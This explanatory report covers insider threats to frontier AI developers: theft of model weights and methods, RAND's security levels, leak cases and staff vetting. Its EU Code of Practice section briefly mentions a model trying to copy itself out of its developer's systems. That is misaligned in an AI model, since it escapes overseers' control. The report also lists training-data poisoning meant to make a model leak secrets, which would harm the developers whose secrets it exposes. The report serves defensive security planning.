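# Insider threats to frontier AI developers: theft and leaking of model weights and research secrets

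## What insiders can take, and what has leaked so far

An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access to an organisation's secrets will misuse that access or be careless with it. Insiders at a frontier AI developer, one of the few companies that build the most capable AI systems, include employees, contractors and interns. They also include trusted outsiders, such as researchers who study a model before its public release, customers with early copies, testers and suppliers. Rivals would pay well for what these companies hold. Governments have taken an interest too, because whoever steals a model can run it without its developer's limits and monitoring.

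### Weights, methods and access

The most obvious target is the model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that they deserve special protection because a thief gets the result of expensive training without paying for it. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, the thief still needs computing power, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief must also know the architecture, the structure of the network before training, though a skilled thief might infer it from the weights themselves. Frontier weights run to terabytes, which makes copying them easier to spot or block.

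Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build, whether recorded in code and documents or known only to engineers. They include network designs, methods for improving a model after its main training, and ways to run it at lower cost. RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

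A thief who learns a method can use it to build better models over several generations, on their own hardware, but does not get a working model straight away. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who obtained the technique before its inventors published it would have had nothing to deploy that day, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

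All this assumes that the rival has computers, data and good engineers. Better methods can reduce the computing power needed, but only so far. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched leading American models on several benchmarks with far less computing power, and it reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model. But that figure left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's hardware spending at well over $500 million. So a stolen recipe is very useful to a large laboratory but of little use to a lone criminal, who would have to sell it. Stolen weights, by contrast, are useful to almost anyone who can rent the machines to run them.

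Methods are also much harder to protect. Some take up tens of thousands of lines of code, while others can be explained in a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect. The attention mechanism, which is central to the transformer (the network design behind modern language models), is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

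Insiders can also give away a company's plans for what to build or release and when. They can give away access too, by sharing the keys and passwords to systems on the company's servers. A plan loses most of its value once the company announces the product. Access lasts until the company cuts it off, but an intruder may use it before then to reach something more valuable.

### Who the insiders are

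Many people who leak secrets do so by accident. For its 2026 study, RAND consulted 20 specialists, mostly in security and AI research, around a workshop in May 2025. They ranked human intelligence, which means getting secrets through people, as the highest-priority threat to algorithmic insights. They were particularly worried about employees inadvertently revealing information in casual conversation or conference talks. Intelligence officers encourage such slips through elicitation, in which they steer a friendly technical conversation towards things the other person shouldn't discuss. AI researchers are promising targets because people in their field value openness and they may not know which details their employer considers secret.

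Disgruntled insiders act on a grievance, perhaps over pay, credit or resources. Departing employees may copy files before they leave, even if they have no grievance. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that Linwei Ding copied Google chip documents before leaving and was convicted in January 2026. Even honest employees remember what they learned when they move to a new job, and may not recognise that some of it is proprietary.

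Other insiders act from conviction, believing that disclosure serves a cause. Foreign states can exploit conviction as well as greed. The American intelligence analyst Ana Montes spied for Cuba out of political sympathy, while the FBI agent Robert Hanssen sold secrets to Moscow for money. States also use threats and romance. In one form of extortion, a recruiter gets the target to do a favour that looks trivial, then explains that it was a serious offence and demands more. Instead of recruiting an insider, a patient intelligence service can train its own candidate, who then applies for the job.

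Trusted outside partners are insiders too, but they are easy to overlook because the developer doesn't employ them. A customer, tester or supplier may hold the same file as an employee but work under another organization's rules and on its machines.

### How RAND grades attackers

RAND's two studies use the same scale of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, which sorts attacks by the people, time and money behind them. The figures for each level are rough upper limits, and each level includes the capacities of the levels below it.

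| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1: amateur | One person with some limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2: professional opportunist | One broadly capable security specialist | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Syndicate: major infrastructure, no access. Insider: significant access |
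| OC4: standard operation by a leading state | 100 people skilled in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
| OC5: top-priority operation by a leading state | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades |

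RAND gave insiders and crime syndicates the same grade because a robust defence against either takes a comparable level of investment, although the measures only partly overlap. A researcher acting alone does not have a million dollars or nine accomplices, so the grade is a better guide to what the defender must spend than to the insider's skill.

The OC3 category is a poor guide to an employee run by a foreign intelligence service, because the OC3 insider has access but few resources. A state can give the same person specialists to supply the tools, handlers to say which files matter, and time to wait for the right promotion. Since the higher categories include everything below them, such an operation belongs in OC4 or OC5, and a company that plans for it as an ordinary staff problem will underestimate it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that planted operatives remain difficult to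 detect even at the fourth of RAND's five matching protection levels, where the main defence is to limit how much any one person can access. They regard the fifth level's government-style clearances as a more direct but still imperfect defence.

### Four incidents

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models in four sizes. It sent the weights only to applicants it approved case by case, who could come from universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories. In early March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described this as the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

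The best public clue to who leaked the files comes from Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who published the transcript of an interview with The Verge under the name shawwn (2023). Presser began downloading the leaked files and found among them a working Meta download link, apparently the leaker's own. Presser reasoned that Meta had generated a separate link for each approved applicant and could match this one to a name, and that the leaker was one of those applicants, not a Meta employee. Presser's inference is sensible, but it is not a statement by Meta.

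The link also showed, on a small scale, how hard it is to recall weights. Presser told others about the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours, but about 90 minutes later Presser had put a full copy of the weights on another company's servers.

Meta did not deny the leak. It sent takedown requests, defended its release strategy, and said it would continue its open research practices (Guzman, 2023, *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate*). In June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the two leading members of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), asked Mark Zuckerberg in a letter how many researchers had received the weights, how Meta had vetted those researchers, and whether it had considered letting them use the model through its own servers instead. The senators put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known the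 model would spread, given how little protected it.

The second case followed in January 2024, when a user with the handle "Miqu Dev" posted a model named "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Testers found that it came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. Some suspected that the French developer Mistral had leaked the model itself for publicity. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", in a statement that VentureBeat reproduced. The files were a compressed and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2 for a few selected customers. Mistral may have found the source through the watermark, a hidden mark that can link a copy to its recipient, but Mensch did not explain. He also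 did not demand removal. A comment under the post suggested only that the poster "might consider attribution". The response was probably mild partly because the model was old and Mistral had already moved on to better ones.

On 26 November 2024, a group of artists who were testing Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, published a page on Hugging Face that let anyone make clips of up to ten seconds. The artists had not obtained the weights. Tibor Blaho, an AI developer who examined the code, found that the page sent requests to OpenAI's own service using fixed login data, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). The code also revealed a little about OpenAI's plans, including signs of a faster "turbo" version.

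The artists attached an open letter that made the source of the leak clear. *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (Goldman, 2024) reported that they accused OpenAI of using hundreds of artists as unpaid testers and publicists and of insisting on approving what they published. OpenAI answered that participation was voluntary and that it asked testers only to use the tool responsibly and keep confidential details private. Digital Trends estimated that the page stayed up for around three hours. OpenAI suspended access for all early users while it investigated.

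The last incident involves alleged sabotage by a developer's own staff, rather than theft. After posts about the affair spread on Chinese social media, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for "maliciously" interfering with the training of AI models (Fortune, 2024). The company then sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. ByteDance alleges that Tian, a doctoral student, altered code in a research project in June and July 2024 out of dissatisfaction with how resources were allocated (TechNode, 2024). It also maintains that the damage did not reach its official projects or other business. Both the motive and the limited extent of the damage are ByteDance's account. Insurance Journal (2024) observed that it is unusual for a Chinese company to sue an intern,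 let alone for such a sum. Press coverage contains no ruling, so the accusation remains unproved. Meanwhile, a paper on image generation that Tian had co-written at ByteDance won an award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Ex-intern sued by ByteDance wins top AI paper award* (2024). Whatever the court decides, an intern doing research at that level needs the kind of access that would make tampering possible.

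### What the public record leaves out

In both weight leaks, as far as the evidence shows, the files got out through an outsider who had received a copy, not through the developer's staff. Meta and Mistral each gave up control when they sent the files out, so stricter vetting of their own employees would not have prevented the leaks. OpenAI's Sora partners were at least as disloyal as Meta's or Mistral's, but they had only access to the model, and OpenAI could withdraw that access the same day.

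Still, all three leaks came to light when the leaker published the material. People who post a model on 4chan or attach an open letter want an audience, while a spy or a thief with a buyer would keep the theft secret. The known cases are therefore a sample of the leaks that were easiest to see, which may partly explain why outside partners are prominent among them.

RAND counted one known case in 2024, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked, and its references point to LLaMA and Mistral's model. Neither involved theft by a developer's employee. Public reports cannot settle whether an employee has stolen frontier weights since then. A company may never notice that someone has copied its files, and one that does might hesitate to announce it because of customers, investors and perhaps an investigation. Many of the national security experts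 RAND interviewed said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND added that most long-running intrusions of this kind last for years before anyone discovers them.

The absence of public reports is some evidence that no employee has posted a current frontier model for anyone to download, because users would identify it within days, as they did with miqu. It is very little evidence that no foreign laboratory has a stolen copy, since a laboratory could run the model on its own machines and study it without ever admitting where it came from.

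## Setting a security target and limiting access

A developer has to decide which attackers it wants to stop before it can choose safeguards. Stopping a resentful engineer acting alone costs far less than stopping one backed by a foreign intelligence service, and nearly every added safeguard slows someone's work. The right target depends on how much harm a theft would do and whether anyone can prevent it.

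### The case for aiming high

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known argument for the highest level of protection in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He published it in June 2024, soon after OpenAI dismissed him. Aschenbrenner thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual work, could arrive by about 2027 and would decide military competition between states. Since a finished model is a file, a rival could steal in one operation what had taken the United States years to build. He most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, because China could run copies of it to design better models and the American lead would vanish. He argued that a lead of one or two years would leave time to make such systems safe, but a lead of one or two months would not.

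Aschenbrenner argued that methods needed protecting sooner than weights. In his view, GPT-4's weights were of little use to China without the methods behind them, but laboratories were already working out the techniques that AGI would depend on. He estimated that better algorithms roughly triple what the same hardware can do each year, and concluded that keeping these secrets for a few years could be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power. Yet he wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers, when perhaps a few dozen needed the details of any one breakthrough. He took some hope from quantitative trading firms, which manage to keep their secrets even though their staff could give away the firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation.

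He wanted companies to start securing weights against states at once, because the work on hardware and data centres would take years. He also thought they could not do this alone, since only a government can vet staff intensively, threaten leakers with prison and draw on what intelligence agencies know about attacks. The measures he thought would eventually be needed include data centres cut off from outside networks, research in guarded rooms built for classified work, and a rule that several people must approve any code before it runs.

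Much of this rests on rumour and unnamed contacts. Aschenbrenner predicted that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, and no public evidence settles whether they did. He most wanted to protect techniques for improving models once fresh training text ran short, such as reinforcement learning. That research led to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI introduced them in September 2024, and DeepSeek published a rival, R1, the following January. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the concept of reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. Tighter security might have kept the engineering details private for longer, but it could not have hidden the idea once the product was on sale.

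*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that describing AI as a matter of national security helps to bring about the dangerous rivalry that Aschenbrenner describes. This is a reason to be careful about government control of research, but it does little to weaken the case for protecting weights from disgruntled employees, because theft would be harmful whether or not the essay is right.

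Heads of AI companies have since given similar warnings. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* about Chinese industrial espionage and "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He said he was sure that people were trying to steal these secrets and thought they "may be succeeding", and he asked for more government help. He described no specific theft and was also lobbying for tighter chip export controls, so his remarks are better evidence of what a well-placed executive believed than of what had happened.

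### If the secrets will leak anyway

Pessimism about security has led some people to give up on secrecy. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, assumed that China was already downloading American laboratories' research and code every night. If so, secrecy mostly hurts honest outsiders. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 for anyone to download. He wrote that adversaries are good at espionage, so if models were closed, a few big companies and hostile states would probably have the best ones, while universities and small businesses would not have access to them.

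Others conclude that developers and governments should prepare for leaks. RAND left such planning outside the scope of its 2024 study but called it important. If a model can exploit certain software flaws, preparing could mean fixing them before anyone outside the developer has the model.

Even if one state is certain to steal a model's weights, that is a weak reason to publish them. A spy agency that steals weights has good reason to keep them to itself. If it does, criminals and terrorists still don't have them. Publication gives the weights to everyone at once, and nobody can take them back, as Meta found with LLaMA. There are other arguments for open models, such as their value to researchers.

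Delaying theft is also useful, even if theft is certain. If better algorithms keep halving the computing power needed to train a given model about every eight months, then after a two-year delay, a competent rival could train an equivalent model with about an eighth of the original computing power. The delay gives everyone else two years to prepare for what the stolen model can do.

Rivals can narrow a developer's lead without stealing any files, for example by distillation, which trains a model on the answers of a better one. According to NDTV's *US and China clash over AI model distillation*, Amodei believes that this can bring Chinese developers "within a few months of the US frontier" but not level with it. If he is right, protecting the weights preserves a lead of months. Whether that lead justifies the cost of protecting them depends on how fast models are improving and how dangerous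 the newest ones are.

Secrecy slows research. Aschenbrenner answered that a company loses if it accepts a 10% slowdown and its competitors do not, but that the country gains if they all accept it, because a lead that grows at 90% of the speed is better than one lost to theft. This reasoning is sound if the slowdown is about 10% and the security works, but he showed neither. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a LessWrong post, predicts that security strong enough to stop any state would slow research a lot, including safety research. It also argues that better security is worth having even if it would not stop the most capable states. This seems right, since most people who might steal from a laboratory do not work for one of those states.

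### RAND's five levels for weights

Companies can use RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to plan their security. Each level is a set of measures that should stop attackers of the same-numbered grade, and it includes the measures of all lower levels. RAND does not tell companies which level to choose.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main protection for weights | Measures that bear on insiders |
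| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateur | Basic security, such as multifactor login | Little beyond ordinary access rules |
| SL2 | Professional opportunist | All copies on a few monitored systems | Security training; insiders outside the threat model |
| SL3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Hardened interfaces, two independent layers of security | Fewer people with access, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme |
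| SL4 | Standard operation by a leading state | Isolated storage, output limits built into hardware, four layers | Advanced insider-threat programme, occasional integrity tests |
| SL5 | Top-priority operation by a leading state | Completely isolated network, eight layers | Supervision of everyone with physical access |

Storing model weights centrally is an early step because someone could steal any stray copy, however well the company guards the main one. But RAND warned that insiders are among the biggest risks for a company that stops at security level 2 (SL2).

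SL3 is therefore the lowest sensible target for a company worried about its own staff. Researchers at this level work with models through hardened interfaces that make the weights difficult to copy. If sensitive operations need a second person's approval, a thief has to recruit or deceive a colleague. RAND also recommends that companies plant decoys to expose intruders and have outside testers act as dishonest employees.

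The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number fell sharply, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND argued that better interfaces ease the conflict, because a researcher who can run an experiment without being able to copy the weights is much less of a risk.

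At SL4, companies do not rely on software alone at the most critical points. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and confidential computing protects the weights even while the processor is using them. The experts strongly supported confidential computing, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. RAND judged at the time that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. In the talk *Security*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a leader of the SL5 Task Force described a group of around 40 people trying to make SL5 available to American laboratories within three years.

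Readers should have less confidence in the higher security levels. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about details of SL3. On SL4 and SL5, some thought SL3's measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation.

### How far a cap on copying helps

The output limits at SL4 rely on the large size of the weights. A model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, would take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, if each parameter took two bytes. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, an insider could copy the file in 16,000 seconds, about 4.4 hours. Under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, the same copy would take 200 days, even if the thief used the whole allowance and nobody noticed.

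A thief could compress the file first. At half a byte per parameter, a less precise copy would be 500 gigabytes and take 50 days to transfer out, which still gives the security team a long time to notice. The cap has to cover the whole system, because otherwise ten accounts could each take a tenth of the file. It also doesn't stop someone from removing a storage drive, so guards and device searches are still necessary.

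RAND reports a heated debate about such limits. Some experts call them very useful and easy to live with, while others call them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Both may be right about different systems. At roughly four bytes per token, a 10-gigabyte cap allows 2.5 billion tokens, or five million answers of 500 tokens. A research cluster might never reach that cap, but a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would reach it early in the day.

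None of this protects methods. A page describing a training technique takes up perhaps 5 kilobytes, so two million such pages could pass under the same cap every day. An engineer who remembers the page can also share its contents without using the network.

### Dividing up what people know

RAND's study of algorithmic insights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published on 20 July 2026, lists 44 attack vectors, or ways an attacker could obtain an insight. Most come from the 2024 study, but six are new: elicitation, former employees, surveillance from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later reveals insights.

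The study's 20 experts judged which attacks were feasible for which attackers and whether the draft defences were strong enough. RAND combined their answers into scores and adjusted its levels where the two did not match. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the experts thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, because these attacks depend mainly on the defender's mistakes. Half of the experts did not attend the workshop in person. Because the scores are based on judgement rather than counts of incidents, a company cannot use them to determine how often each kind of theft occurs.

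The study's insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, use the same attacker grades and add to the measures for weights. Their central principle is compartmentalisation, dividing information so that each person sees only the part needed for their work. One team might know how a company selects its training data and another how it designs the network. The company would combine the two parts only when a training run needs them, so a thief in either team could take only that team's part.

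ISL1 adds little to ordinary good practice. At ISL2 compartmentalisation is informal, and teams stop sharing sensitive research with people who don't need it. At ISL3 each compartment has a name, an access list and its own confidentiality agreement, and software enforces the boundaries. ISL3 also bans personal devices from AI research. At ISL4 encryption separates the compartments, so that even a privileged user in one cannot read files in another, and two people must be present for access to the most sensitive insights. Companies may also use canary traps, which means giving different people slightly different false details to trace a leak. At ISL5 nobody may work in more than one of the top compartments. ISL5 also bans remote work on protected insights, restricts travel and may include living quarters on site.

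Limiting access can hold back AI research, which often advances when someone combines ideas from different areas. An engineer puzzled by an unstable training run may never learn that the data team has already found the cause. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect noticeable constraints at ISL3, and at the top two levels they expect security to change how the whole organisation works. They also think protecting secrets will conflict with productivity more than protecting weights does, because a company can lock up a file without restricting everyone's conversations.

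AI assistants complicate this further. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase might show an engineer material from a compartment they aren't allowed to access. ISL4 forbids assistants that run on outside machines. A frontier developer can comply by hosting its own, but that assistant would need the same access limits as the staff who use it.

The experts agreed that compartmentalisation was essential but disagreed about expensive physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Most of those from intelligence backgrounds considered these measures essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. A company could reasonably set different targets for different assets, protecting its weights at SL4 and most of its methods at ISL2.

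### What companies promise and the law requires

European law comes closest to requiring specific measures. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to secure the model and its physical infrastructure adequately. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to comply. Companies that sign must state which attackers they intend to stop, and these must include insiders. The code lists background checks for people who could reach unreleased weights, training in how to recognise and report insider threats, and hardened interfaces that, for example, limit output. It also treats the model as a possible insider that might try to copy itself out of the company's systems.

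This looks a lot like SL3, except that signatories may use other measures that meet the same objectives. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the duty in the Act applies whether or not a provider signs. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

American state law relies on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties". Developers must follow their published frameworks, but the law sets no minimum security standard. It also treats stolen weights as a reportable safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury, so an employee could steal a company's best model and the company might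 have no duty under this law to tell the state. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The strictest federal rule on staff access may be in a framework that the public cannot read. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary cooperation with developers, and the law firm Morgan Lewis listed insider-risk controls among the matters the order made more important (*Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). The Center for American Progress reports that the administration finalised a framework under the order in early August but declined to publish it. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the framework reportedly has the government review models for 30 days, during which the models stay in high-security environments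 with detailed access logs and limits on employees' access. The text was still secret in mid-October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

The announcements of 29 September 2026 added little on theft. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". On the same day, six companies signed a two-page voluntary accord. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes its four layers as internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. These layers cover dangerous capabilities and models that hack other systems, but no reported term covers weight theft or insiders. Auditors could still review insider security if a company asked them to.

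Companies' own standards can be more specific, but companies can change them. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard applies to models that could help an unskilled person make chemical, biological or similar weapons, and it is partly meant to stop criminals and others from stealing those models. Anthropic narrowed the standard in May 2025, about a week before first applying it to a model, Claude Opus 4. The change excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request more access. Anthropic introduced strong measures at the same time, including two-person approval for access to weights and early limits on outgoing data. But RAND had insiders such as engineers with standing access in mind at SL3, so a company could meet the revised ASL-3 standard and still fall short of SL3.

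Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. It now states many of its plans for stronger security as public goals and grades its own progress. One reason it gave was RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need government help.

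## Vetting and monitoring staff, and protecting those who speak out

Even a company that tightly limits access has to give it to some people, so it must decide whom to trust and how closely to watch them. OpenAI faced this problem in September 2026, when staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive meeting room. On 9 October federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. He is presumed innocent, and jury selection for his trial is due to start on 20 January 2027.

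### The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan

*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) sets out the sequence of events the FBI alleges. In mid-August Alfozan asked an AI assistant for OpenAI staff which rooms held six or more people and where outside partners usually met. Between 24 and 30 September, a chatbot account linked to his wife was used to ask for help building a recorder with encrypted storage and a speech trigger. Prosecutors attribute the requests to Alfozan and have not charged his wife. They say he hid the device on about 28 September, two days before staff found it. By 5 October there was a camera in the room, and it filmed him checking behind the television. That day security staff searched a bag he had left in a printer room and found a second circuit board of the same make.

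Alfozan faces a single charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with trade secret theft or espionage. Nobody could recover files from the device's memory card, but prosecutors say his own computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September, many of them about "what may be trade secrets" (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026).

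The alleged Saudi contacts explain why officials spoke of national security. According to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), court records describe WhatsApp messages between Alfozan and a member of the royal family about AI projects in the kingdom. In May the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan answered "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. He also allegedly used an internal AI tool to identify OpenAI officials likely to meet Saudi ministers, and he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. The messages and the ticket would also be consistent with going home to a new job, but that would not explain a hidden recorder.

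Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first ordered Alfozan held, partly because the Saudi consulate had offered to pay any bond the court set. The defence then filed a motion saying prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered foreign agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was assuming, without support, that the investigation was complete. On 24 November Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

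The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke Alfozan's release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gave 3 December as the hearing date. His lawyer says he has kept to all his conditions. According to a caption in KQED's report, he planted the device on 5 October, but by the Justice Department's dates, staff had already found it by then.

If the allegations are true, OpenAI's controls worked much better after the discovery than before it. Cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded Alfozan near the room on ten days in September, and the company could retrieve the questions he had put to its AI assistant. But the room itself had no camera, and the rule that only executives and their assistants could book it did not keep an engineer from walking in. The AI assistant helped him find a target, and OpenAI has not said whether his questions set off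 any alert. If prosecutors describe the recordings on his computer correctly, the bugging went on for weeks. Software that looks for files leaving the network could easily miss a recorder that stores sound on its own card, but a locked door and a disabled USB port would have cost very little.

### What caught insiders can teach

Researchers in the CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University have collected cases of insider crime since 2001. Dawn Cappelli, Andrew Moore and Randall Trzeciak summarised them in *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats* (2012). The people who stole intellectual property were mostly scientists, engineers, programmers and salespeople, and usually took material they had worked on and were authorised to access. Many took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving.

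CERT's researchers describe two types of insider. The "entitled independent" acts alone and feels that the work is theirs. The "ambitious leader" recruits colleagues to collect more information than one person could access alone, often to start a business or help a competitor.

When someone resigns, the security team can use the 30-day finding to focus its review on the previous month's downloads, provided it has kept the logs. This doesn't help with people who leave without notice or who plan to stay.

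The critical-path model tries to explain how an employee comes to commit a harmful act. Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers set it out in 2015 in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. It starts with predispositions, such as a history of breaking rules or a network of risky contacts. Stress follows, perhaps from debt, divorce or a missed promotion, and then behaviour that worries colleagues. The last step before the harmful act is a poor response by the organisation, which may ignore the warning signs or dismiss the person so abruptly that their grievance grows. In this model, managers can still change the outcome quite late by offering help, giving the person a fair hearing or quietly reducing their access.

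Both bodies of work rely on offenders who were caught, so they probably underrepresent careful thieves, as the public record of AI leaks does. Investigators who know a person is guilty will also find warning signs in almost any life. To learn how well debt or resentment predicts theft, researchers would need to know how many indebted or resentful employees never steal, and that number must be very large. The model is a reasonable guide to supporting people in difficulty, but a poor basis for scoring staff on how likely they are to betray the company.

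### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when thieves are rare. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, including five thieves, and its monitoring flags 80% of thieves and 1% of everyone else. It would flag four thieves and about 50 innocent people.

- Thieves flagged: 0.80 × 5 = 4
- Honest staff flagged: 0.01 × 4,995 ≈ 50

Of the 54 people flagged, four (about 7%) are guilty, and one thief goes undetected. If the 1% error rate applied to each week instead of the whole year, investigators would face about 2,600 false alarms a year.

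Alarms are more likely to be right when monitoring focuses on a group in which theft is more common. If 300 people are about to leave and three of the five thieves are among them, the same monitor would flag 2.4 thieves on average and about three honest leavers, so an alarm would be right almost half the time. However, this check would miss the two thieves who plan to stay.

An alarm should therefore lead to a discreet check by a person, since an automatic response would nearly always suspend an honest employee. Software that looks for unusual behaviour will also tend to wrongly flag people whose jobs are unusual, such as a safety researcher who reads documents from many different teams.

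### Background checks, clearances and nationality

AI companies are hiring people who used to do counterintelligence work for governments. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic has hired 33 people for counterintelligence roles in 2026, up from 14 in 2025, and OpenAI has hired 22, up from nine. Most of the salaries range from $200,000 to $500,000. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, and Anthropic has former CIA deputy director David Cohen on an advisory council. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence services for "internal risk" jobs that involve monitoring its own staff.

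The hiring figures measure effort, and nobody has published data on whether the new teams catch anyone. The requirements for the job have risen. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) reports that OpenAI's current advertisement for a senior investigator asks for at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, while one from early 2024 asked for three years' experience.

Few people object to basic checks on identity, employment history and criminal record. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for its jobs, and checking documents and references is an obvious answer. Security advisers quoted by Huxiu would also examine candidates' finances and social lives, or even give them lie-detector tests. A 1988 US federal law forbids most private employers from using such tests in hiring. The tests also produce many false alarms. In a hypothetical example published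 by the US National Research Council in 2003, a test that caught eight of ten spies among 10,000 employees would also flag about 1,600 innocent people.

Security clearances involve much deeper checks, but only the government can grant them, and it does so for classified work and almost always to citizens. Requiring clearances for frontier research would therefore exclude many of the people who do it.

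The argument for treating some nationalities with more caution is that certain states can pressure their citizens abroad. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges citizens to support state intelligence work, and an engineer with parents in China may have good reason to fear refusing. Even an honest employee can be in this position, so an interview about loyalty would not reveal the danger. Anthropic also warned investors that states might pressure its staff after they join.

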